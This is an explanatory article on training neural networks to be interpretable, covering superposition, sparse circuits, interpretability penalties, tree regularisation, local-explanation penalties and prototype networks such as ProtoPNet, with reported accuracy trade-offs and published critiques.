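# Training neural networks to be interpretable without losing accuracy

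## What it means to train a network to be interpretable

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to do a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a piece of text. People can look at every number inside a network and still be unable to tell how it reaches an answer. Most interpretability researchers try to explain a network after it has been trained. A smaller group changes the network's design or training so that the finished network is easier to understand. Their main difficulty is that such a network may perform its task less well than an ordinary one, or may need more computing power to do it equally well.

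A network consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. A common choice of function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations depend on the input.

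Training begins with random weights. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 62 million of them, and large language models have billions. The training program feeds examples through the network, computes a number called the task loss, which is large when the outputs are wrong, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment of a text, so its task loss is high when it gave a low probability to the one that followed. The task loss does not reward a network for being readable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the training procedure but do not choose the resulting behaviour.

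### Explanations, and two ways of getting them

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as "the ability to provide explanations in understandable terms to a human". In the survey, an explanation is ideally an if-then rule, or at least something a person could turn into one. Understandable terms come from knowledge of the task. They might be patches of an image rather than single pixels, or words rather than the lists of numbers that represent them inside a language model.

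This definition is broad enough to count the source code of the Linux operating system and a very deep decision tree as interpretable, although nobody could hold either in mind. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) is stricter because it assumes a reader with limited time and computing ability, for whom a rule with a thousand conditions is useless even if each condition is clear. Anyone who trains a network to be interpretable has to decide how strict to be, because the training procedure needs a measure of readability. The size of the explanation is an obvious candidate.

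Zhang and colleagues divide methods into passive interpretation, which starts from a trained network, and active interpretability intervention, which changes the architecture or the training process beforehand. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) calls the same two groups "post hoc" and "intrinsic", while *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) keeps "passive" and "active". Zhang and colleagues also sort methods by the form of explanation they produce. The table lists the forms from the most explicit to the least, with a typical passive and active method for each.

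| Form of explanation | Passive: explain a finished network | Active: change the training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Extract a decision tree that approximates the network | Favour networks that a shallow decision tree can approximate |
| Hidden semantics (what internal neurons stand for) | Generate the image that most excites a neuron | Add a loss term that pushes a unit to respond to one pattern, such as animals' heads |
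| Attribution (credit or blame for parts of the input) | Mark the pixels that most influenced the answer | Train the network so that its attributions agree with prior knowledge about which features matter |
| Examples | Find the training images that most affected a prediction | Add a layer that compares each input with learned prototypes |

In their overview, Zhang and colleagues listed eight active methods and several dozen passive ones. They called the active approaches underexplored and described making a network interpretable "without harming its performance" as an open problem. They added that more and more recent work was filling the gap.

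One reason to train networks to be interpretable is that passive analysis, which studies networks after training, has suggested that they do not necessarily learn representations people can easily interpret. If a network has no such representations, better analysis tools will not help much. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) collects supporting examples. Image classifiers have recognised elephants by the texture of their hide rather than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) solved it with a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, which researchers understood only in retrospect. This last example also gives some support to passive analysis, since researchers did decode the finished network, although the model was small and the task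 had a known mathematical structure.

### Superposition

Trained networks are also hard to read for a more mechanical reason. Many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron in an image network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its activation alone does not show which of them is in the picture.

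In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how such neurons can arise. They trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a colour or a dog's snout, and having two dimensions means the network has only two numbers to record all five. When the features were often present, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are neurons, by letting features share neurons, is called superposition.

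In the pentagon example, sharing neurons makes room for three more features but causes occasional errors. Suppose the two numbers are the activations of two neurons, and feature A produces the activations (1, 0). Its neighbours on either side, B and E, sit 72 degrees away and produce (0.31, 0.95) and (0.31, −0.95). The first neuron responds to A, B and E, so it is polysemantic. If B appears alone, it produces a false signal of 0.31 for A, which a ReLU with a suitable threshold can remove. If B and E appear together, their activations add up to (0.62, 0), which is indistinguishable from a weaker A. Elhage and colleagues call such errors interference. They are rare when features are rare. If each feature is present in one input in ten, independently of the rest, B and E appear together in one input in a hundred.

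Larger networks gain more from superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that real networks act as noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. Their evidence comes from toy networks on artificial data, and they said it was unclear how far it applies to real networks. If they are right, superposition improves performance, and a method that suppresses it reduces the number of features a network can store, so a larger network would be needed to compensate.

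### Sparsity, circuits and ablation

Several active methods for language models limit how much of the network can be in use. Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are active on any one input. Weight sparsity means that most connections between neurons are fixed at zero, whatever the input. In a network with only activation sparsity, each neuron still connects to thousands of others, so a researcher who wants to know what feeds a neuron has thousands of weights to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) imposed both kinds of sparsity in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, and they allowed one activation in four to be nonzero.

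A circuit is the small part of a network that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a bracket in computer code. Gao and colleagues describe it as a set of nodes (neurons, and the channels through which layers pass information) joined by edges (the nonzero weights). Other things being equal, a circuit with fewer edges is easier to understand, so they use the number of edges as their main measure of interpretability.

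Researchers check a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off part of a network, or freezing it at its average value, to see what changes. In the simplest case, described by Räuker and colleagues, a neuron detects only dogs, so ablating it should make the network worse at recognising dogs. For a whole circuit, ablating everything outside it should leave the behaviour intact, and ablating only the circuit should destroy the behaviour.

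Passing this test is limited evidence of a circuit's faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Freezing a neuron at its average removes its variation, and the network may behave differently when that variation returns. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other inputs. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass in early trials and used averages instead.

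### Penalties and constraints

The commonest form of active intervention adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

minimise over θ:  L(θ) + λ · Ω(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L(θ) is the task loss. Ω(θ) is the interpretability penalty, a number that is large when the network is hard to understand by some chosen measure. The developer sets the constant λ, which determines how much extra task loss is acceptable in exchange for a lower penalty. As a made-up example, suppose training could produce either a network with task loss 0.20 and penalty 9 or one with task loss 0.23 and penalty 3. With λ at zero, the first network has the lower total. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.29 and 0.26, so the second, more interpretable network has the lower total. The two totals are equal at λ = 0.005.

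Researchers also use this recipe outside language models. *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (2026) applies it to predicting survival in a blood cancer, with a penalty that pulls the network towards a second model that people can read directly.

The penalty Ω has to change smoothly with the weights, because training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. Many natural measures of simplicity jump instead. The number of nonzero weights, for instance, stays constant until a weight reaches exactly zero and then drops by one. Developers have to replace such a measure with a smooth substitute, so the penalty approximates a measure that itself only approximates what a person would find clear.

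The alternative is a hard constraint. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general problem as minimising the loss plus a weighted penalty, subject to a condition that the model must satisfy. Choosing a decision tree, or a particular network architecture, is a constraint in this sense. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step, so the network stays sparse even if a dense one would have a lower task loss.

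Barbiero and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by what they guarantee. A penalty is averaged over the training examples, so it encourages the desired property near those examples but doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. An architecture with the property built in has it on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. For example, if the output depends only on the values of ten named concepts, two inputs with the same ten values must get the same output.

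The guarantee covers only the property that the designers specified. A weight-sparse network has few connections, but its neurons may still mean nothing to a person. Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing connections from networks made individual neurons no easier to interpret. Rudin and colleagues concede that solutions to their own formula "would not necessarily be sufficiently interpretable to use in practice". An active method therefore needs a test of its explanations that is independent of the quantity it optimised.

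A researcher can plot performance against interpretability by training one network at each of several values of λ or levels of sparsity. The capability-interpretability frontier is the best interpretability obtainable at each level of performance, for a given method and model size. Researchers disagree about whether networks on this frontier must always perform worse than ordinary ones. Rudin and colleagues call the choice between accuracy and interpretability a false dichotomy in general, and Barbiero and colleagues call the trade-off an artefact of model design.

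### Three ways to state the cost

The accuracy loss of an active method is how much less accurate its network is than an ordinary one. A reported loss means little unless the reader knows which other factors were the same for both networks.

One option is to train both networks with the same number of weights on the same data and compare their accuracy. This is easy to understand, but it leaves out any extra computation the active method needs. A second option is to give both networks the same training compute, meaning the same total amount of arithmetic, and compare their losses. A third is to measure how much more compute the active method needs to reach the same loss as the ordinary network. Gao and colleagues use this last form, reporting that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, in training and in use, than dense models of comparable capability.

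The following example is invented. An ordinary language model trains for 1,000 hours on a graphics processor and reaches a loss of 2.50, predicting the next word correctly 50.0 percent of the time. An interpretable model of the same size trains with a penalty that makes each step take four times as long, so it needs 4,000 hours to train on the same data. It ends with a loss of 2.54 and an accuracy of 49.5 percent. If its developers stop at 1,000 hours, its loss is 2.60. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers its loss by 0.10, so it needs 10,000 hours to match the ordinary model's loss.

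| Comparison (invented figures) | Ordinary model | Interpretable model | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at equal size, same data | 50.0% | 49.5% | Half a percentage point |
| Loss at equal compute (1,000 hours) | 2.50 | 2.60 | 4 percent higher loss |
| Compute needed for a loss of 2.50 | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours | Ten times the compute |

All three rows describe the same method, but a reader of the first would think it gives up almost nothing, while a company paying for the computers would probably reject it after seeing the last. The rows give such different impressions because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the interpretable model's loss is higher by *g* at equal compute, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers its loss by *s*, then it needs 10^(*g*/*s*) times the compute to catch up. In the example, *g* and *s* are both 0.10, so it needs ten times the compute.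 If the curve were half as steep, the same gap in loss would require 100 times the compute.

Comparing networks of equal size can also err in the other direction. Some networks have many weights but use only a small share of them on any one input. Such a network looks wasteful next to an ordinary network with the same number of weights, but may look much better next to one that does the same amount of arithmetic.

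## Tree regularisation: penalising networks that a small decision tree cannot imitate

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's breathing rate is above 20, with a prediction at the end of every branch. A person can work through a small one by hand. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks so that a small tree could reproduce most of their predictions. Their aim was human-simulability, meaning that a person can go through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. They hoped to achieve this with little loss of accuracy because training can produce many networks of similar accuracy, and some may be easier to imitate than others.

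### Counting the questions

Their method, tree regularisation, starts by running the network on a set of training examples and turning each output into a yes or a no. It then fits a decision tree to those answers. The tree learns from the network's answers and never sees the correct ones, so it copies the network's mistakes too. Finally, the method counts the questions each example passes through between the top of the tree and its answer. The average of these counts is the interpretability penalty:

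Ω(W) = (1/N) · Σₙ PathLength(tree(W), xₙ)

Here W is the network's weights, xₙ is the nth of N examples, and tree(W) is the tree fitted to the network's predictions. Suppose a tree reaches a prediction for 60 of 100 patients after one question, 30 after two and 10 after three. Its average path length is (60 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 10 × 3) / 100 = 1.5. Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to the size of the whole tree because a tree with one long branch for a few unusual patients is still quick to use for everyone else.

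Like many measures of simplicity, the average path length changes in jumps, so training cannot use it directly. A tiny change to one weight usually flips none of the network's yes-or-no answers, so the tree and the penalty stay the same. When an answer does flip, the fitting program may choose different questions for the tree, and the length jumps.

To get around this, Wu and colleagues trained a second, smooth network to estimate the path length. This surrogate takes all the main network's weights as its input. Its own weights, ξ, are chosen to minimise

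Σⱼ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ, ξ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

Each Wⱼ is a setting of the main network's weights for which the program has already fitted a tree and computed the true path length Ω. The surrogate's estimate is Ω̂, and the last term keeps ξ small. The main network minimises its task loss plus λ · Ω̂(W). As its weights change, old examples no longer represent them well, so the program regularly retrains the surrogate on recent settings. It also uses random settings and settings from separate, unpenalised training runs, because a single run produces too few examples.

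On speech data, one pass through the training set took 3,977 seconds with tree regularisation, compared with 2,117 for an ordinary network. Retraining the surrogate only once every 25 passes reduced the average to 2,191 seconds.

### Where accuracy held and where it fell

Wu and colleagues tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. They used four kinds of data:

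- 100 synthetic sequences, labelled by a known rule
- hourly measurements from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis
- records of 53,236 patients with HIV
- recordings of 630 English speakers, in which the network had to detect "stop" sounds such as *b* and *g*

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table shows selected results, with the average path length in brackets. For sepsis and HIV, that length is the total over several outcomes that one network predicted together.

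| Task | No penalty | Moderate tree penalty | Strong tree penalty | Decision tree trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sequences | 0.934 (37) | 0.944 (22) | 0.828 (3) | 0.921 (29) |
| Sepsis: need for ventilation | 0.878 (94) | 0.881 (61) | 0.675 (26) | 0.851 (76) |
| HIV: low count of CD4 immune cells | 0.698 (67) | 0.726 (54) | 0.614 (24) | 0.594 (62) |
| Speech: stop sounds | 0.962 (69) | 0.900 (28) | 0.708 (17) | 0.867 (59) |

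On the first three tasks, a moderate penalty shortened the tree by a fifth to two fifths, and AUC rose slightly. On speech, AUC fell as soon as the penalty had any effect. Under a strong penalty, AUC fell on every task, sometimes abruptly. On speech, for example, it dropped from 0.863 to 0.747 when the average path shortened from 25 questions to 23.

Some of the gains came from a weak baseline, because the unpenalised networks in the table are the same size as the penalised ones, which was too large for some tasks. An unpenalised sepsis network with 30 units instead of 100 scored 0.893 on ventilation, better than any of the 100-unit tree-penalised networks. For the CD4 count, the best unpenalised network scored 0.712, which was still worse than with the tree penalty.

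Wu and colleagues place more emphasis on a comparison with L1 and L2 penalties, the usual ways of simplifying a network. L1 penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 penalises the sum of their squares. On the synthetic task, the tree penalty reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path of 10 questions, while L1 and L2 needed more than 25. On speech, its AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than theirs at path lengths of 20 to 30. This shows that small weights do not make a network easy for a tree to imitate. The comparison is a weak test of the tree penalty, though, because neither L1 nor L2 was designed to shorten trees.

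### Does the tree explain the network?

After training, the user has a network that makes the predictions and a tree that approximates it. Wu and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of test examples on which the two give the same answer. Fidelity ranged from 81 percent for in-hospital death among sepsis patients to 93 percent for several other outcomes.

These agreement rates mean little without the rate for a tree that makes the same prediction for every input. If a network predicts survival for 90 percent of patients, a tree that always predicts survival will agree with it 90 percent of the time.

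In a longer paper, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, the same group (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) argued that perfect agreement would be undesirable, because the network should be free to do better than a tree on difficult cases. They also warned that a small tree with, say, 95 percent fidelity may not exist for a given task. But when the network and its tree give the same yes-or-no answer, they are both right or both wrong. Any advantage the network has in accuracy must therefore come from cases where they disagree, which the tree does not explain.

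The sepsis trees illustrate the problem. A specialist found the ventilation tree sensible because its questions concerned breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital looked odd to him because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some young patients with organ failure a low one. The researchers took this as a clue about variables missing from the data. However, fidelity was lowest for this outcome, so the oddity may have been in the tree and not in the network.

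Even a tree that matched all of the network's decisions would leave part of the network unexplained. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studied idealised networks with a single hidden layer, using a measure of complexity that is large when a function bends sharply. A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1, which makes it infinitely complex by this measure. Yet for a box-shaped region of inputs, Kumar constructed a smooth score of finite complexity that gives exactly the tree's decisions when a threshold is applied. Two models can therefore make identical decisions from very different scores. Wu and colleagues fitted their trees to yes-or-no answers, so the trees do not show why the network ranks one high-risk patient above another, although AUC depends on that ranking.

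Tree regularisation therefore produces a network whose decisions a small tree can usually predict. This makes the network easier to audit than an ordinary one, but it does not make its internal computation any easier to read.

### A separate tree for each region

One small tree may be too crude for a whole population. Doctors, for example, apply different rules to surgical patients than to other patients. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) let experts divide the inputs into regions, such as levels of illness, and fitted a separate tree to the network's predictions in each.

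The obvious penalty is the sum of the regional path lengths. In practice, training lowered the sum by giving everyone in a simple region the same answer while a complicated region stayed complicated. The researchers therefore penalised only the most complex region:

Ω(W) = maxᵣ Ωᵣ(W)

where Ωᵣ is the average path length in region r. This produced balanced trees but made training about nine times longer, apparently because two regions took turns growing and shrinking. A function called sparsemax, which spreads the penalty over the few most complex regions, removed the delay.

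They tried the variants on an artificial task with five regions, 250 noisy training points and 5,000 test points.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Most complex region only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The regional penalty did well here partly because the true pattern consisted of five rectangles, one per region. It also gave the best results at short path lengths on four public datasets and on intensive-care and HIV data. Fidelity averaged 89 percent.

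Wu and colleagues found that the original method of tree regularisation was unreliable because the surrogate's accuracy depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and repeated runs often ended in different networks. They stabilised it by generating more training examples for the surrogate, removing randomness from the tree-fitting program and pruning branches that did not improve the tree. Each region also needs its own surrogate. On the intensive-care data, an ordinary pass took 2.4 seconds, while training five surrogates took about 40 seconds.

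### Penalties on local explanations

Other researchers ask for a simple explanation around each input. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) introduced ExpO. For each training example, ExpO creates slightly altered copies, runs the network on them and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The penalty is the formula's average squared error. This error changes smoothly with the weights, so ExpO doesn't need a surrogate.

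On seven small regression datasets and a larger one about songs, ExpO improved the fit of local explanations by at least 25 percent, and often by more than 50 percent. Prediction error fell on three of the eight datasets and stayed about the same on the rest. ExpO can change which features the network relies on, but it does not prescribe them. An earlier method, Right for the Right Reasons, does so by penalising a network for being sensitive to features that a user has marked as irrelevant.

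Plumb and colleagues also point out that a linear formula describes a small decision tree badly, because the tree's output changes in steps. A network can therefore be simple by one measure and complicated by the other.

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, June 2026) applies a similar penalty to mesomorphic networks, which have a linear explanation built in. For each input, such a network generates a set of coefficients, multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficients are supposed to show how much each feature matters, but the paper shows that they can be meaningless. If the true rule is y = x₁ + 3x₂, then y is 14 for the input (2, 4). The coefficients 1 and 3 give 14, but so do 7 and 0, or 0 and 3.5. Because the network generates new coefficients for every input, it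 can predict perfectly with false ones. The L1 penalty in the original design can make this worse, because it is lower for 0 and 3.5, which add up to 3.5, than for the true coefficients, which add up to 4.

Their remedy, local fidelity regularisation, requires the coefficients for one input to work for its neighbours as well:

Ω(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ (f(x̃ₖ) − ŷ(x̃ₖ))²

The K neighbours x̃ₖ lie between x and similar training examples. Here f(x̃ₖ) is the network's output for a neighbour, and ŷ(x̃ₖ) is the prediction for that neighbour using the coefficients for x.

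In a synthetic test, the true effects of two features at one point were 0.67 and 0.90. The original network gave −0.005 and 0.009, as if neither feature mattered, while the penalised network gave 0.66 and 0.91. Their prediction errors were almost identical, at 0.0115 and 0.0118, so comparing accuracy would not have exposed the false explanation.

Hammer and colleagues then used seven public datasets on subjects such as credit risk and software defects. The penalty brought the explanation error close to zero and raised the network's average AUC from 0.808 to 0.818. AUC rose on five datasets and fell on two, with the largest fall, from 0.787 to 0.752, on a dataset with 1,636 features. CatBoost, a leading method that combines many decision trees, averaged 0.829. Logistic regression, a simple linear model that people can read directly, averaged 0.820. On these datasets, the penalty improved the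 network, but a user who wanted an interpretable model could have done as well with logistic regression.

### Penalties that encode expert knowledge

A penalty can also steer a network towards what experts already believe. *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* tests two such penalties on 812 patients in Helsinki, predicting whether each would die within five years of diagnosis. One pulls the network's predictions towards those of a logistic regression that uses only age and the blood level of the enzyme LDH. Of 122 test patients, the unpenalised network was right about 84 (68.9 percent), the logistic regression about 85 (69.7 percent) and the best penalised network about 88 (72.1 percent). The difference of four patients between the two networks could easily be chance, especially as 88 was the best result from eight penalty strengths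 tried on the same test set.

The other penalty pulls each patient's prediction towards the average outcome for their clinical stage, and it lowered accuracy at most penalty strengths. The stages are coarse. Of the 812 patients, 595 were in stage 2, and 55 percent of those 595 died within five years. Pulling all their predictions towards 55 percent keeps the network from using differences between them.

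*Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (Fouladi and Rahmani, 2026) encodes knowledge as a ranking of features by importance. Its method, IGBO, penalises a network whose feature importances depart from the ranking. At each step, IGBO computes the change that would best lower the task loss and the change that would best lower the penalty, instead of combining the loss and penalty in a weighted sum. If the two changes conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other, so that a small enough step lowers both the loss and the penalty.

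The only experiment uses synthetic data with ten features and 1,000 training examples. A small neural network, the teacher, supplied the ranking, and a linear model was trained with and without IGBO. The linear model's squared error was 1,004 without IGBO and 292 with it, while the teacher's was 1.8. These figures do not support Fouladi and Rahmani's conclusion that the ranking guided the model to a better solution. The penalty was no lower with IGBO (0.0005) than without it (0.0004). A linear model trained on squared error also has only one minimum, and with eleven weights and 1,000 examples it can hardly overfit, so the baseline had probably not finished training.

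### Why a penalty can raise accuracy, and when it will not

When data are scarce and noisy, many networks fit the training examples, and most of them have partly learned the noise. A penalty that favours networks resembling the true function supplies information the data lack. The five-rectangle task is a clear example.

The benefit depends on the amount of data. Suppose 30 percent of a certain group of patients die within five years, and an expert guesses 35 percent. An estimate from 10 patients will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and averaging it with the expert's guess cuts the typical error to about 8. With 10,000 patients, the estimate from the data alone is typically off by about half a point, and averaging it with the guess raises the error to 2.5. A statistician would give the guess less weight as the data grow, but a developer cannot weaken the penalty in the same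 way without making the network uninterpretable.

Large models are usually closer to the second situation. They learn from enormous datasets, and nobody knows a short list of questions that predicts the next word of a text, so a penalty favouring one would pull the model towards something false. There are practical obstacles too. Trees and linear formulas are readable only if their inputs mean something to a person, and single pixels do not. A fully connected surrogate with 25 hidden neurons, the size Wu and colleagues used, needs 25 weights for every weight in the main network, which comes to about a million weights for their largest sepsis network and 25 billion for a language model with a billion weights.

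## Prototype networks: classifying by comparison with learned examples

Prototype networks classify an image by comparing its patches with patches from training images. Unlike a single pixel, a patch may show something recognisable, such as a bird's head or a car's headlight. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. They wanted the explanation to be part of the calculation that produces the answer, rather than constructed post hoc.

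### From a patch to a class score

ProtoPNet starts from a convolutional network, an image classifier that slides small pattern detectors called filters across a picture. Chen and colleagues took standard networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and removed the final classifying layer. The rest of the network, called the backbone, turns a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers that describe roughly one patch of the photograph.

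A prototype is a list of the same length. The bird classifier has ten for each of 200 species, or 2,000 in all. For each prototype p, the network finds the closest cell z in the grid and turns the distance between them into a similarity score:

similarity(p) = max over z of log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) )

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is exact. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2. For each species, the last layer multiplies every similarity score by a weight and adds up the results to get the species' score.

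One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The first prototype for that species, a head from a training photograph, most closely matches the bird's head, with a similarity of 6.499. The second, a wing, matches the bird's wing with a similarity of 4.392. If both prototypes have a weight of 1, they add 10.891 points to the score for red-bellied woodpecker. The network repeats this for its other prototypes, and the correct species gets the highest total. A user can see each matched patch, the training patch it was compared with and the points the match contributed. Unlike networks that predict through human-named concepts, this network doesn't need anyone to label heads or wings for training.

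### Three stages of training

The first stage trains the backbone and the prototypes together, while the last layer's weights stay fixed. Each prototype counts 1 towards its own species and −0.5 towards every other. Training minimises the task loss plus two penalties:

task loss + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over cells z of image i and prototypes p of its own species

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over cells z of image i and prototypes p of all other species

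The cluster term, Clst, is small when every training image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation term, Sep, has a minus sign, so it falls as the image's patches get further from the nearest prototype of any other species.

In the second stage, the program replaces each prototype, a list of numbers that so far corresponds to no picture, with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species. That cell holds the numbers the network computed for one patch of the image, so a user can look at the patch to see what the prototype represents. Chen and colleagues proved that this replacement, called projection, leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a lead of about 14 points even in the best case, so the guarantee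 covers only very confident predictions.

The third stage retrains only the last layer. An L1 penalty pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

### Accuracy, and what combining networks recovered

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that used the same backbones and the same cropped bird photographs.

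| Backbone | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

Prototypes raised accuracy for the two weakest backbones and lowered it for the others. When each method used its best backbone, ProtoPNet was about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. On a dataset of 196 car models, its accuracy was within three points of the ordinary networks' accuracy.

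Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones raised accuracy to 84.8 percent on birds and 91.4 percent on cars. The bird figure is higher than that of any single network in the table, but the combined model has to run three backbones. Combining three ordinary networks would probably raise accuracy too, so the result does not show that a network can use prototypes without losing accuracy. The combined model still adds up points for visible matches, but a user has up to 30 prototypes per species to check instead of ten.

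### Training filters to respond to one object part

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) made a simpler change in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, adding a penalty that pushes each filter in the upper layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. Each filter produces an n × n map with one activation for each position in the image. The penalty compares this map with n² templates, each with a single peak in a different place, and one flat template. The penalty is low when maps from images of the filter's own category fit one of the peaked templates and maps from all other images fit the flat one. Training needs no labels for object parts.

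To test the filters, Zhang, Wu and Zhu measured how often the region that activated a filter overlapped with a part that people had outlined. In VGG-16 networks that each recognised one of six animals, the filters' average score rose from 0.50 to 0.77 out of 1. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points in all 12 tests with a single category, but rose by 0.5 to 8.0 points in all eight tests with several categories. The researchers suggest that clearer filters early in training made later learning easier. The interpretable networks also had an extra layer, which may explain some of the gain.

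### Similar to the network, or similar to a person?

Chen and colleagues relied on examples to show that ProtoPNet's prototypes stood for recognisable parts, and did not measure whether they did. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) challenged this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* They argued that the explanations work only if the network scores patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested whether patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and whether the reverse holds.

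In the first experiment, the researchers altered photographs imperceptibly so that a prototype would match the wrong place. In one example, a bird-head prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than it had given the real head, though the network still named the species correctly. On 200 random test images, they could move the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5 percent of cases with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93 percent with a ResNet-34. Training on deliberately altered images cut these rates to 34 and 27 percent, but accuracy on normal images fell from 75.8 to 56.3 percent with ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent with ResNet-34.

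Such alterations can mislead most neural networks, but they do not occur by accident, so the second experiment is more relevant to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen when data come from several sources. The networks were 80 to 82 percent accurate on test images compressed in the same way, but only 45 to 50 percent accurate on the original versions. They had evidently learned to use traces of compression to identify the species. The explanations did not reveal this, because they showed matching patches of birds, and a person would assume that the networks had matched features of the birds.

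Compressing random training images from every species largely solved the accuracy problem. The networks then scored 76 to 78 percent on the original images, at most two points below ProtoPNets trained on uncompressed images. But a developer would have to suspect the problem before trying this fix, and could not see it by looking at the prototypes.

Studies with people have had mixed results. In *HIVE* (2021), participants' ratings of how alike the matched patches looked had no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's similarity scores. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation was 0.06. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are unreliable at grading vague qualities on a fine scale, and that HIVE hid the scores ProtoPNet uses. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification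 Models* (2022), 15 users looked at ProtoPNet's prototypes and guessed which of ten classes they belonged to. They were right 98 percent of the time but judged only 27 percent of the prototypes fully useful. This test shows that the prototypes resemble their class, but it does not involve the matches the network uses to make a decision.

### Measuring and repairing the prototypes

In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) evaluated prototypes by measuring their consistency and stability instead of relying on opinions. They used bird photographs on which people had marked 15 body parts. A prototype is consistent if its best match falls on the same body part in at least 80 percent of the test images of its species. Stability is how often the match stays on the same parts after random noise is added to the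 image. Across five backbones, only 15 to 32 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent.

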